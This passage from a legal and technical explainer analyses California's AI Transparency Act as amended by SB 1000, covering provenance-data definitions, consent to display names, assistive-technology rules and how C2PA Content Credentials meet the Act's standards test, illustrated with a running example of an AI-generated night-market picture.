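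| Dana crops the picture | No | Nothing new |
| Brightwater's system removes the man, 12 October | Yes | Brightwater; the editor's name and version; 12 October and the time of the edit; a new identifier; "altered" |

Brightwater's disclosure does not have to mention Fernhill. Someone who reads only that disclosure will learn that an AI system altered the picture, but may reasonably and wrongly assume that the picture began as a photograph of a real market, even though every required detail would be accurate.

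Fernhill's disclosure could correct this if it survives. The clause that sets out Brightwater's duty does not expressly require Brightwater to preserve another company's disclosure, and the crop may already have broken Fernhill's signed record. A watermark might remain, but the reader would have to suspect Fernhill's involvement and try a tool that can detect the watermark. Brightwater can prevent the misunderstanding by keeping Fernhill's record and linking its own record to it, which the C2PA format allows.

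### Assistive technology

The final required item, starting on 1 January 2029, is whether the system is "designed to primarily function as assistive technology". This requirement came out of the dispute over synthetic voices. In a letter to the California Assembly's privacy committee, Disability Rights California argued that AI voice tools "function as a substitute for natural speech" for people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and ALS, a disease that gradually destroys muscle control, including the control needed for speech. The group suggested exempting audio-based assistive technology.

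Its concern that marking such voices would misrepresent their users' words and reveal a disability is weaker for a hidden disclosure than for a visible or spoken label. Someone who orders coffee through a speech device normally leaves no file to check. The concern is much stronger for a recorded speech or a voice message, especially once large platforms start displaying origin information in 2027. A listener who learns that an AI system generated the voice may assume it also wrote the words.

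Becker feared that people would abuse a full exemption. His February draft exempted accessibility products only if they were designed to prevent people, as far as technically feasible, from downloading or storing the output. That condition would have made it harder for a scammer to save an unmarked recording, but it would also have kept a disabled user from saving a speech to post online.

After Becker replaced the exemption with the new disclosure item, the Assembly committee suggested delaying the item to give disclosure technology time to adapt. The August amendments suspended the whole Act until 2029 for assistive systems, whether they produce sound, images or video.

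The definition of assistive technology broadly covers products that people use to "increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities of individuals with disabilities", but the words "designed to primarily function" narrow the exemption considerably. It applies to a voice generator built for people who cannot speak, but not to a general voice-cloning service, even when a customer with ALS relies on it all day.

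The exemption depends on the system's design, so it also leaves part of Becker's concern unresolved. A scammer with an account on a genuine assistive voice system could make unmarked recordings until 2029. The $50,000 penalty for falsely presenting a system as assistive would not apply, because the provider's description would be true.

From 2029, assistive systems must include the full disclosure and indicate that they are assistive, while companies such as Fernhill and Brightwater must indicate that their systems are not assistive. This partly addresses the fear of misrepresentation, because anyone who checks a recording will have reason to think the words may be the speaker's own. But it worsens the privacy problem, because the disclosure will point directly to a probable disability and the Act gives users no right to decline it. Someone who wants to keep a disability private may therefore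 prefer a general voice generator, whose disclosure will show only that the voice is synthetic.

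## What now counts as provenance data

The disclosure that Fernhill puts in Dana's picture is one kind of origin information that a file can contain. A camera, an ordinary editing program or Dana herself could add more. The Act's general term for this information is "provenance data". SB 1000 replaced the definition of that term, and the definition affects what a provider's checking tool must show people and what large platforms must look for from January 2027.

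### From purpose to format

The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) defined provenance data as data in any format that was included in digital content or its metadata for "verifying the digital content's authenticity, origin, or history of modification".

The chaptered text of SB 1000, which CalMatters reproduces, drops both tests and adds a new one. Provenance data is now information about a file's origin and modification history, in a format that complies with or is interoperable with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". The most likely candidate is the specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

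Suppose Fernhill marks its pictures with its own invisible watermark, which only Fernhill's software can read. The watermark was provenance data under the 2024 text, because Fernhill put it in the picture to verify where the picture came from. It is no longer provenance data, however accurate and durable it is. Fernhill's tool must still let people assess whether Fernhill's system made the picture, but it no longer has to show them the details in the watermark. Platforms can ignore the watermark.

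Dropping the purpose test widens the definition to include data that nobody recorded for verification. Most cameras record their model and the time in each photograph in a format called Exif, which Japanese industry associations publish. A platform could have argued that this data fell outside the 2024 definition because photographers mainly use it to sort pictures and compare settings, but that argument no longer works. If Exif counts as a qualifying specification, a platform that routinely deletes the camera model to save space could violate the rule that starts in 2027 against knowingly stripping such data.

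The platform's best reply would be that the new definition covers origin "and" history of modification, whereas the old one covered authenticity, origin "or" history of modification. Exif data contains much more about where a photograph came from than about later edits. But a strict reading of "and" would oddly exclude any record of a newly generated picture, because the picture has no modifications. A court would more likely accept a record that gives the origin and whatever history there is.

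Provenance data also no longer has to be inside the file. C2PA's implementation guidance describes "manifest repositories", databases that store signed C2PA records separately from the pictures or recordings they describe. If Fernhill had kept Dana's record in such a database and put only a short code in her picture, the 2024 definition would have covered the code but probably not the record. The new definition can cover the record too, which helps when a website discards metadata.

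The new definition also brings the rest of the Act closer to AB 853's rules for platforms, which already had a standards test. The California Senate's privacy committee explained in April that the redefinition was meant to align the whole Act and to ensure that platforms "are deciphering such information". A companion bill by Assemblymember Wicks, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1000, completes this alignment by changing the platform rules. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) requires platforms to detect provenance data "embedded into, attached to, or otherwise associated with" content, which includes records stored elsewhere. It also exempts them from acting on anything that does not meet the standards test.

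### Three overlapping terms

An AI provider must put a latent disclosure, which has a fixed list of contents, in its output. Provenance data is broader, because it can come from anyone and can include details not on that list. System provenance data is provenance data that nobody could reasonably link to one specific user and that either describes the type of device, system or service behind the content or relates to the content's authenticity. SB 1000 did not change the wording of this definition, but system provenance data now has to pass the format test too, because it is a kind of provenance data.

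The reference to authenticity therefore covers less than it did. Suppose a fact-checking group attaches a note to a photograph that reads "we confirmed that this event happened". The note concerns authenticity, but it is no longer provenance data because it describes neither the photograph's origin nor its edits. It therefore cannot be system provenance data either.

| Information | Provenance data? | System provenance data? | Latent disclosure? |
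|---|---|---|---|
| Fernhill's name and its system's version, in a standard signed record | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the other required details |
| All the required details, in a format that the industry recognizes but no standards body has adopted | No | No | Yes |
| Dana's name, in a standard signed record | Yes | No | No |
| The model of the camera that took a photograph, in a standard signed record | Yes | Yes | Not an AI provider's, though camera makers have their own duty from 2028 |

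The second row shows a gap that SB 1000 narrowed but did not close. A latent disclosure must be compliant or interoperable with "widely recognized industry standards", but that clause does not mention a standards-setting body. A provider could therefore use a format that the industry recognizes and meet its own duty, yet produce a disclosure that no platform has to read. Becker complained about this mismatch when he introduced the bill. It will matter little unless a large provider relies on something other than C2PA records.

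### The end of "personal provenance data"

Dana's name needs separate treatment because it describes a person. The California Legislature's Assembly privacy committee noted in June that metadata can contain personal information about whoever created or modified the content. The 2024 text created a category called "personal provenance data", which covered both personal information, as well as unique information about a device, system or service that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. The text barred a provider's checking tool from showing either.

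SB 1000 deletes the category and refers only to "personal information", as California's consumer privacy law defines it. The Act has contained that cross-reference since 2024, so the change is smaller than it looks. In *What Is “Personal Information”?*, the California Privacy Protection Agency describes the definition as covering anything that identifies a person or household, or could be linked to one. A camera's serial number, which used to fall under the second part of the deleted category, is still personal information if someone can connect it to the camera's owner.

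The deletion has a clearer effect on signatures. In 2025, AB 853 had excluded information inside a digital signature from personal provenance data. If a freelance photographer signed a picture with a certificate in her own name, a checking tool could show the name without asking her. That exclusion disappeared along with the category, so the tool now needs her consent. This is awkward because a signature is supposed to identify the signer. A tool provider could argue that the privacy law excludes information that people have lawfully made public themselves, which may cover a photographer who publishes under her own name. That argument would be weak for a picture she signed but never published. A signature in a company's name raises none of these problems.

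### Consent to show a name

The 2024 ban on showing personal provenance data had no exception for users who wanted their names shown, but SB 1000 creates one. The Senate committee explained in April that some users may be "looking for attribution".

The consent must be express, clear, conspicuous and in plain language. It must come from the user the information is about, and it covers only the information that user has specified. The user must also receive a notice that lists the personal information the tool may show and warns that personal details embedded in an exported file stay in it permanently and cannot be recalled from "copies already in circulation".

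Suppose Dana wants credit for her night market picture. Before she exports it, Brightwater's editor displays the notice and lets her choose among her name, email address and city. If she chooses only her name, Brightwater's tool may show it to anyone who checks the picture, but not her email address or city. A sentence in Brightwater's terms of service would not be enough to permit this, because it would be neither conspicuous nor specific to what Dana chose.

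The warning is technically sound. Under C2PA's guidance, software can redact an entry in an existing record, so Dana could remove her name from her own copy a month later. But a friend who had already downloaded the picture would still have a copy with her name in it.

The rule is harder to apply when the information is about someone else. If Dana adds "my brother Marco at his noodle stall" to the record, she cannot consent for Marco. Marco may not be able to consent either, because the Act provides only for consent by a "user" and he has never used Brightwater's editor. If he can't, the tool would have to leave him out of the record.

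The tool also needs a record of the person's consent. If a third company added Dana's name, Brightwater's tool will find the name in the file but may find no record of what Dana agreed to, and the Act does not require companies to include one. A cautious tool provider will hide every personal name that did not come from its own system. That protects people who never agreed, but it also hides the credit that other users asked for.

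The larger weakness is that the consent rule applies to what the tool shows, not to what the provider embeds. Brightwater could write Dana's account name into every file without asking. Its own tool would have to hide the name, but anyone with an independent program that reads C2PA records could see it. Other privacy law might stop Brightwater, and the Act forbids it to demand more personal information than is strictly necessary as a condition of using its AI system, but neither is the same as requiring consent before a provider puts a name in a file.

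### When an identifier or a time points to a person

Two of the details that every latent disclosure must convey, the unique identifier and the time and date, can also lead to a person.

Fernhill probably keeps a log that connects each picture's identifier to an account. The log would let Fernhill associate the identifier with Dana, which a stranger who has only the picture could not do. The Act does not specify whose knowledge determines whether information is "reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user".

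If Fernhill's knowledge counts in deciding whether an identifier is personal information, most identifiers are. Fernhill would then have to put the identifier in the disclosure, but its tool would have to hide it from anyone who checked the picture unless Dana consented. If only the stranger's knowledge counts, the tool can show the identifier. This second reading makes the Act easier to follow, but it leaves Dana exposed if Fernhill's log leaks or a court orders Fernhill to hand the log over. The privacy law's definition is wide enough to support the first reading.

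Fernhill can avoid much of the difficulty by giving each picture a new random identifier. Such an identifier reveals nothing by itself, and the Act does not require Fernhill to connect it to an account. An identifier built from Dana's account number is much riskier because all her pictures would share a recognizable string, so anyone who could attribute one of them to her could attribute the rest.

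A timestamp is more likely to identify someone when the system is less busy. A service that makes a million pictures a day averages almost 700 a minute, so "6:40 p.m." does not single out anyone. At fifty a day, the average is one every 29 minutes, and the same timestamp probably matches only one picture. Someone who knows that Dana was using the service at that moment, perhaps from an office network's records, could then conclude that the picture is hers. SB 1000 made this situation more common by removing the threshold of one million users. The Act does not set a level of precision, so a small provider could reduce the risk by recording the time to the nearest hour, though an attorney enforcing the Act might object to much coarser rounding.

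A hobbyist who modifies an open-source image generator and offers it to the public is a covered provider, and the disclosure must convey the provider's name. If she works under her own name, every picture that strangers make with her system will contain it. Read literally, the Act also prohibits her tool from showing that name without the consent of the "user" it concerns, even though the disclosure must include it. Using a business name would avoid both problems.

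### The WITNESS study

The most detailed warning about these risks comes from WITNESS, which wants provenance systems to succeed. The group joined C2PA's work early, as it recounts in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025). On 8 July 2026, it launched the study *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* at a meeting in Geneva. According to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, the study works through seven adversarial scenarios, and a separate research paper covers the technical analysis. The scenarios are invented, so they show how harm could happen but don't measure how often it does.

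In one scenario, a documentary maker's foreign distributors require her to use software that writes C2PA records. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches these details to every file she exports, using an identity add-on from another group, CAWG. The setting that turns this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She happens to film a confrontation between managers and workers who are organizing without official recognition. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organization abroad, but the file contains her name.

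Mike Masnick brought the scenario to a wider audience seven weeks later, in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026). He argued that laws aimed at AI fakes, especially the European Union's AI Act, are turning a voluntary technology into infrastructure that can expose people who use no AI. He still called watermarks "incredibly useful" in many cases.

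The scenario doesn't fully support the headline. No AI law requires the filmmaker's software to record her name. Her distributors require the software, and its maker chose to have it record her name by default. A legal mandate contributes only indirectly, by making C2PA tools more common. Her name is in signed metadata, not a watermark, so she could have removed it in seconds if she had known it was there. The harm therefore comes from the default and the obscure setting.

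California's text would give her little protection. Her software is not a generative AI system, so the consent rule does not apply to it. If she had used an AI editor instead, the rule would have barred the editor's own checking tool from showing her name, because filling in a setup form is not express consent to put the name in a file. The organization that received the clip could still have read the name with another program. From 2028, new cameras sold in California must embed a latent disclosure by default. The disclosure must include the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time, but it need not include the owner's name.

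AB 2713 specifies that large platforms' display duties do not require them to "maintain, display, or allow a user to download personal information", but it does not forbid them to do so. Platforms also may not knowingly strip a digital signature, and the bill makes no exception for a signature that names a person.

### Exposure without a name

Several other dangers in the study do not depend on a name. In one scenario, a human rights organization removes identifying details from footage shot in a conflict zone. The record still shows which software made it, and the organization has used the same software on many videos published under its name. Few others in the region use that software, so a hostile government can work out who filmed the footage.

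California's rules would not prevent this kind of inference, and for AI-made or AI-edited content they supply some of the information it uses, because the disclosure must include the system's name and version. That detail fits millions of people if the system is a popular image generator, but it could narrow the search to a single office if the system is a specialized one that a dozen people use. One could argue that in that case the detail is "reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user" and so falls outside system provenance data, but the provider would still have to include it in the disclosure.

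The study also describes a government that collects C2PA records from months of an activist photographer's published work and uses them to map the photographer's movements, though no single file reveals much. NCC Group's *Privacy and Security Challenges of Content Provenance and Authenticity Systems* similarly notes that assessing cases individually can miss the risks of aggregation. The danger is greatest for people already at risk. SMPTE's *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (2025), the abstract of a talk to film and television engineers, warns that field journalists may face physical danger if details of their identity, location or equipment are exposed. The Act does not require a location, which would be the most revealing item in such a collection. But its definitions give no guidance on whether to judge a file alone or together with the same person's other published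 work.

Checking a file can also create a record of the person who checks it. Depending on the software, verifying a picture may send a request to an outside server, which can log the reader's internet address, the time and the picture. SB 1000 addresses this risk more directly than it does most of the others, because it restricts what AI providers may do with personal information from people who use their tools. The restriction does not cover independent programs that read C2PA records.

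WITNESS's broadest concern is that a government could require people to attach their identity before they publish. C2PA's specification does not prevent this. California's Act instead requires the provider's name, not the user's, and makes the display of a name depend on consent. But a later legislature could add the user's name to the required information with a short amendment, and the technical system would already be in place.

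### The designers' answer

C2PA's own documents do not name the study, but they contain most of a reply to it. C2PA's technical specification describes adoption as "opt-in", and its white paper (2025) separates the specifications from the products that companies build with them. On that view, the fault in the filmmaker's case lies with the software company that turned identity on by default. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes how identity moved outside the core specifications, which is why the filmmaker's software needed an add-on to record her name.

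C2PA can also point to its advance assessment of possible harms, which rated them by severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and impact and drew on WITNESS's own consultations.

This reply is fair about where the filmmaker's name came from, but it offers her little protection. "Opt-in" refers to a company's decision to adopt the standard, but she had no real choice once her distributors insisted on it. Separating the specification from the product also leaves privacy up to each software maker. WITNESS notes that the specifications contain no consent mechanism or opt-out for the server requests that signing and checking can trigger.

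One privacy risk is part of C2PA's core design, so even carefully built products have it. Every C2PA record needs a signature backed by an X.509 certificate. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, calls these certificates "inescapably linkable" because the authority that issued one can always recognize it. One of his examples is a Banksy-like artist who wants to sign many works under one pseudonym without revealing a legal identity. More private credentials could be added alongside the signature, but they would not replace it.

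The weakness matters less for AI images than for photographs. Fernhill can sign every picture on its servers with the same company certificate, so the signature does not distinguish Dana from any other customer. A camera with its own certificate would put the same recognizable mark on every photograph its owner took, even if the owner never entered a name.

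## Industry standards and C2PA Content Credentials

The Act also requires a latent disclosure such as Fernhill's to be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards". It doesn't name a standard, so Fernhill has to work out which ones qualify. C2PA records matter to AI companies because they are the most obvious way to meet this requirement.

### The wording of the standards test

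The text the California Legislature passed in 2024 called for a disclosure "consistent with widely accepted industry standards". SB 1000 changed both parts of that phrase, replacing "consistent" with the stricter "compliant or interoperable". A compliant disclosure follows a standard's published rules, and an interoperable one works with software that other companies have built to the standard. Under the 2024 wording, a private format could have been "consistent with" a standard simply because it did not conflict with it.

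The change from "accepted" to "recognized" loosens the test slightly, if it changes anything. An industry can recognize a standard before most companies have accepted it in their products. The drafters may have seen no difference, since a spring analysis from the California Legislature still described the bill as saying "widely accepted", and SB 1000's findings also use those words. But Senator Josh Becker said in August that the bill "strengthens interoperability with emerging international" standards, and it is easier to call an emerging standard recognized than accepted.

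The definition of provenance data sets a stricter test, because it requires a specification that companies widely use and that an "established standards-setting body" has adopted. A format that passes this test will almost certainly pass the test for disclosures, so Fernhill has good reason to aim for the stricter one from the start.

### Why C2PA is the usual candidate

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. According to C2PA's announcements, Sony, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon later joined its steering committee, and TikTok followed in July 2026. The companies that help write the format therefore include several that must mark AI content under the Act and several that run large platforms.

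Other recognized standards also cover origin information. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, publishes metadata fields for photographs and a list of terms for how a picture was made, including one for pictures generated by an AI model. A provider could write that term into ordinary metadata, but anyone could change it without leaving a trace, and the Act requires a disclosure that is extraordinarily difficult to tamper with. C2PA uses the same IPTC terms inside a signed record. The IPTC also promotes C2PA, and IPTC (2026) answers common questions from broadcasters, publishers and news agencies about adopting it. Support from a separate standards organization is good evidence that C2PA's specification is "widely recognized".

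C2PA's status as an "established standards-setting body" is a little less certain. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls it a "non-profit, multi-stakeholder standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation". The Act doesn't require government recognition, independence from industry or a minimum age, and industry groups write many of the standards that computers rely on. A company that wanted to avoid the format would therefore have a weak objection if it argued that C2PA is a five-year-old industry group whose members have a commercial interest in the outcome.

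Approval by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would remove the doubt. C2PA released version 2.1 of its specification in September 2024, after editing it partly to prepare it for ISO. C2PA (2024) described sending it through ISO's fast-track procedure, but ISO does not seem to have published it yet. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper from 30 July, calls the specification an "international standard". However, its references give an ISO number for the container format C2PA uses to store its records, but not for the specification itself.

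C2PA's designers preferred existing technology to new inventions, so they built their records from parts that other bodies had already standardized (C2PA, 2025). That made the format easier to adopt, but an ISO standard for the container that holds these records does not cover the statements a company puts in them.

ISO approval would also not make the specification "widely adopted," because companies can ignore an ISO standard as easily as any other. The approval would cover only one version of the specification, which C2PA keeps revising. Under C2PA's rules, checking software has to support only one version and may skip any part of a record that it does not recognize. Software built for the ISO version could therefore read only part of a newer record, though that would probably still count as interoperable.

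### How a C2PA record works

Version 2.4 of the specification was current by July 2026. It replaced version 2.3, which C2PA dated 5 January 2026. Records have the same basic structure in both versions.

Once Fernhill's system has made Dana's night market picture, Fernhill's software first writes several *assertions*, which are statements about the file. One is that an AI system created the picture, and it includes the system's name and the time. Another contains a hash of the picture file, which ties the record to that exact file. The hash leaves out the space where the record will go, because a record cannot contain a hash of itself. Since version 2.2, software may also leave older kinds of metadata out of the hash. If Fernhill's does, someone could rewrite an ordinary caption in the file and the hash would still match.

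The software then writes a *claim*, which lists the assertions with a hash of each one, and Fernhill signs the claim with its secret key. This single signature protects the whole record. If someone changes the picture, it no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If they also change the assertion to fit the new picture, it no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature check fails.

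Fernhill includes a certificate so that people can tell whose signature it is. In the certificate, a company called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a named holder. Secure websites use the same kind of certificate. C2PA maintains a *trust list* of the authorities that issue certificates for C2PA records. Since version 2.0, this list has covered certificates for hardware and software, not for individual people. Fernhill can also ask an outside time-stamping service to sign the current time, so that people can still check the record after the certificate expires.

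When Brightwater's editor removes the man two days later, it leaves Fernhill's record as it is and adds a new one. The new record lists, as an *ingredient*, the picture that the editor opened. It also points to Fernhill's record and includes a hash of that record. A reader can trace the picture's history back from Brightwater to Fernhill. Only the last record, which C2PA calls the active one, has to match the current pixels.

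Brightwater's record can include much more information than the Act requires. C2PA's white paper gives an example very similar to Dana's edit. An AI system removes a tree from the background of a photograph, and the record marks the rectangle where the tree used to be, 415 pixels wide and 390 high, and describes what was there.

Dana's crop is the weak point in this chain because she made it with ordinary software on her phone. If the phone kept Fernhill's record, Brightwater's editor, which has to check its ingredients, could report that the picture no longer matched the record. If the phone dropped the record, the editor could list the picture only as an ingredient of unknown origin. C2PA lets an editor label such an ingredient as AI-generated if it has that information, but Brightwater has no way to get it.

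C2PA also classifies edits differently from the Act. Its specification calls an edit "editorial" if it changes the content's intent or meaning, regardless of the technique. The crop that hides one of two fighting men is a minor modification under the Act but clearly editorial under C2PA. The C2PA format has entries for cropping and resizing as well as larger edits, so a provider that records every step will disclose more than California requires.

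### What a validator checks

A *validator* is software that checks C2PA records. If someone gives it Dana's edited picture with both records still in place, it will

1. find the active record, which is Brightwater's, and read its claim;
2. check the signature with the public key in Brightwater's certificate;
3. check the time stamp, if there is one, and whether the certificate authority has revoked the certificate;
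4. compare each assertion with its hash in the claim;
5. check the ingredients, including Fernhill's record;
6. calculate the picture's hash again and compare it with the one in the record.

C2PA's deployment guidance calls a record "valid" if nobody has tampered with it or the picture, and "trusted" if the signer is also on the trust list. The difference is important because people can issue certificates to themselves. A forger could make a certificate in the name "Fernhill", sign a record with it and get a valid result, but not a trusted one. A reader who sees only the word "valid" could easily miss that the signer isn't on the trust list.

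Even a trusted record can contain false information. If Brightwater's editor falsely described the removal as a human edit, the signature would still protect that statement from tampering. A camera can also produce an accurate record for a photograph of a screen showing an AI image. C2PA acknowledges this limit. Under its guiding principles, its specifications should not judge whether provenance data is good or bad. They only provide a way to check that the statements belong to the file and are "correctly formed, and free from tampering".

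### Where the required details go

Most of the items the Act requires have an obvious place in a C2PA record, though the Act's list doesn't follow C2PA's structure. The table uses Dana's original picture from Fernhill.

| Required item | Closest place in a C2PA record | Entry for Dana's picture | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's name | Signer's certificate, or a custom field | Fernhill | Partial |
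| System's name and version | "softwareAgent" | Fernhill's image generator, October 2026 release | Direct |
| Time and date | "when" | 2026-10-11, 01:40 UTC | Direct |
| Unique identifier | The record's own label, or a custom field | A random code | Close |
| Created or altered | "c2pa.created", or "c2pa.opened" followed by an edit | "c2pa.created" | Direct |
| Assistive technology, from 2029 | Custom field only | "No" | None |

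The provider's name is the most awkward of the current items because C2PA has a field for the software but no separate field for the company behind it. The certificate names the holder of the signing key, which will usually be Fernhill. But if Fernhill pays another company to sign its pictures, the certificate will name that company, and a reader may mistake it for the provider. Fernhill should therefore also state its name in the record, which it can do in a custom field. Companies label these fields with their own internet domain so that two companies do not use the same label for different things.

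The system's name fits easily in a Content Credential, but Fernhill has to decide whether "the system" means its app or the AI model inside it, since the two may have different names and versions. C2PA's newer "AI disclosure" assertion can include the model's name separately, so Fernhill can give both instead of choosing.

The Act does not say which time zone to use or which time to record for a long editing session. C2PA's time field settles both points. The times in C2PA's examples are always in Coordinated Universal Time, and each edit can have its own time, so Brightwater would not have to choose one for the whole session. The times still come from the provider's own clock, and a time stamp from an outside service shows only that the record existed by a certain moment.

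Every C2PA record has a unique label, which identifies the record rather than the picture. If Fernhill signs the same picture again, the new record will have a new label. Such a label probably satisfies the Act's loosely worded requirement. A provider that wants a permanent number for the picture itself can use a custom field, as the white paper suggests.

Software can tell whether content was "created or altered" from the first entry in a standard C2PA record, which must be either "created" or "opened". It should rely on that entry instead of the IPTC term for the type of source, because the term can be misleading. In one of the white paper's examples, an AI system enhances an existing picture, but the record labels that step with the term for content made entirely by a model. A program that read only the IPTC terms could mistake the enhanced picture for a wholly synthetic one. In the example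 with the tree, the record instead uses the term for a mixture of AI and other material.

The assistive technology item has no standard field. Fernhill could create one, but if every provider does the same, a platform will have to recognize hundreds of labels to tell whether a voice came from a speech device. C2PA has until 2029 to define a shared field, and it has added new kinds of assertion in several recent versions. It may hesitate to add this one because the field would reveal so much about a person.

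A C2PA record can also contain information that the Act does not require, such as the user's prompt, reference images and model settings. A prompt might include personal details, such as the name of an ex-husband. The white paper advises developers to get the prompt writer's consent before embedding a prompt, but this is only guidance. A provider that wants to comply with the Act at the lowest risk should leave the prompt out.

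### Lost, revoked and false records

The most common problem is that the record disappears. C2PA's guidance warns people not to take screenshots of marked files or export them again with tools that remove metadata. Users who don't know about this warning may lose the record by accident, and anyone who wants to deceive others will remove it deliberately. The guidance also suggests treating content without a valid record "cautiously", which isn't very practical while most genuine photographs have no record. C2PA's main answer is to combine the record with an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, a number that software calculates from the content, so that people can find a stored copy if the record is lost.

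Problems with certificates are less frequent but more serious. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its C2PA signing service after a photographer used the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. The camera had signed a false history with a genuine key, without anyone stealing the key or breaking the cryptography. Revoking the certificates also cast doubt on authentic photographs signed with them.

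A time stamp limits this kind of damage. Suppose someone steals Fernhill's signing key in March 2027 and the certificate authority revokes the certificate. Dana's picture from October 2026 should still pass if its record has a time stamp from an outside service, because a validator can confirm that Fernhill signed it before the theft. Without the time stamp, the validator can't distinguish her picture from a forgery that the thief made in April and backdated to October. Time stamps matter more for an AI company than for a photographer, because the company may use one certificate for millions of pictures. Sharing a certificate protects Dana's privacy, but a single theft could then cast doubt on everything Fernhill has signed.

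False statements are the hardest to deal with because the cryptography works as intended. Someone could copy Dana's picture, paste it into a new document in an ordinary editing program and export the result. If the program has no data on where the pasted pixels came from, its record may accurately show that a person created a new document but omit Fernhill.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) calls C2PA a promising idea but advises against relying on it yet for "financial disclosures, journalism, or legal evidence". Apple (2026), which was introducing a rival system, argued that an attacker can compromise a C2PA history at any point in the chain of edits and that a viewer "has no way to detect such a failure". This is true when a compromised editing program signs false statements with a valid key, but not in general, because a validator does detect altered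 pixels, altered records and revoked certificates.

C2PA has responded to these worries mainly with its conformance programme, which began on 4 June 2025. Companies submit products that write or check records, and C2PA tests whether they follow the specification and meet its security requirements. Certificate authorities have to pass too. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and applicants were waiting in a queue.

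The programme makes it less likely that careless software will sign incorrect data. It would also give people a reason to distrust records from products that haven't passed. But C2PA examines products rather than individual pictures, so a camera that passes can still sign a photograph of a screen. Companies may skip the programme and declare that they follow the specification. C2PA warns that records from such products may not always work with other companies' software, and it advises buyers to ask for a demonstration.

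These weaknesses do not disqualify C2PA under the Act's standards test, which depends on whether the industry recognizes a standard, not on whether the standard is secure. They matter more for the separate requirement that a disclosure resist removal and tampering.

The Act also does not require a provider to pass the conformance programme. This helps hobbyists who offer modified image generators to the public, because they can write C2PA records with free software and sign them with certificates they made themselves. Such records would be valid and follow the format, so the hobbyists could reasonably call them compliant. The records would not be trusted, however, and someone checking an image might see a warning about an unknown signer. Becker's claim that small developers can afford standard provenance data is probably true of writing the records, but getting strangers to trust them takes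 more work.

### Cameras, platforms and Apple's own system

The number of companies using C2PA also matters for the definition of provenance data, but it depends heavily on what one counts. In February 2026, C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of Content Credentials. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), published in July, makes the weaker claim that over 500 members and 6,000 affiliates support the standard. An affiliate can support a standard without building anything, so the 54 tested products are a firmer figure, although they exclude products whose makers did not join the programme or were still in its queue.

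Cameras began supporting C2PA before AI systems did, but adoption was slow. According to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025), Leica and Nikon began adding support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. Google and Samsung brought it to phones around the end of that year. PetaPixel spent two weeks testing a browser extension that displays C2PA records and found it "mostly useless" because so few of the pictures it came across online had any. It blamed the uneven rollout, not the extension.

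Support for Content Credentials had improved by the summer of 2026. C2PA's deployment guidance lists LinkedIn, YouTube and a US Department of Defense media site as sites where visitors can see them. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification added support for live video, which an AI provider would need if its system generated a talking presenter in real time.

A court would probably find that C2PA is a "widely adopted" specification, even if a platform that did not want to read C2PA records argued that 54 tested products are too few. No other signed format for images, video and audio has comparable backing, so if C2PA did not qualify, the platform rules that begin in January 2027 would apply to almost nothing. Courts usually avoid readings that leave a law without effect.

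Apple is the notable exception among the large technology companies. On 15 September 2026 it published the design of Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The camera's sensor signs the raw pixel data at the moment of capture, before the phone's operating system can access it. Apple's cloud servers then develop the data into a viewable picture, in a system that Apple says prevents even its own staff from seeing it. The phone collects a signed time stamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and another after the photograph. The last stamp before the photograph and the one after it prove that the picture was taken between those two times.

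Reference Image is Apple's own system, not a version of C2PA, though some coverage has blurred the distinction. gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026), a summary of a PetaPixel article from 12 October, discusses Apple's "involvement" in content authenticity together with C2PA. But it considers only what would happen "if Apple were to implement content credentials natively", and Apple has not announced that it will. The headline of InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) more accurately describes the design as moving trust "away from C2PA".

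Apple's two main complaints about C2PA are partly fair. C2PA cameras usually process a picture in software before signing it, so malicious software could alter the picture before it is signed. Signing at the sensor prevents this. Apple also says that C2PA can tie a photograph to a particular device or person, the same problem Paquin described with recognizable certificates. Apple promises that an outsider cannot tell whether two reference images came from the same phone.

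Software developers have also criticized the design, according to InfoQ, because someone could photograph a screen with it, as with any camera, and because its promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) is more favorable but notes that the feature leaves some questions unanswered. Gregory works at WITNESS, which began building tools for verifiable photographs fifteen years ago and discussed the idea with Apple in about 2016.

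Apple's choice has little effect on AI companies under the Act, because Reference Image certifies photographs, but it matters for California's rules on platforms and cameras. A record in Apple's private format is not provenance data unless it is interoperable with a widely adopted specification, so a platform could lawfully ignore it in 2027. From 2028, the camera rules require new devices to embed a disclosure by default. A mode that the photographer has to switch on would not be enough, so Apple would have to add a default disclosure to its later phones.

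### A provider that uses only its own watermark

Suppose Fernhill decides against C2PA and marks its pictures only with a watermark it designed itself. The watermark contains a code that leads to a permanent web page with all the required details. Fernhill's free checking tool reads the watermark reliably, but nobody else's software can.

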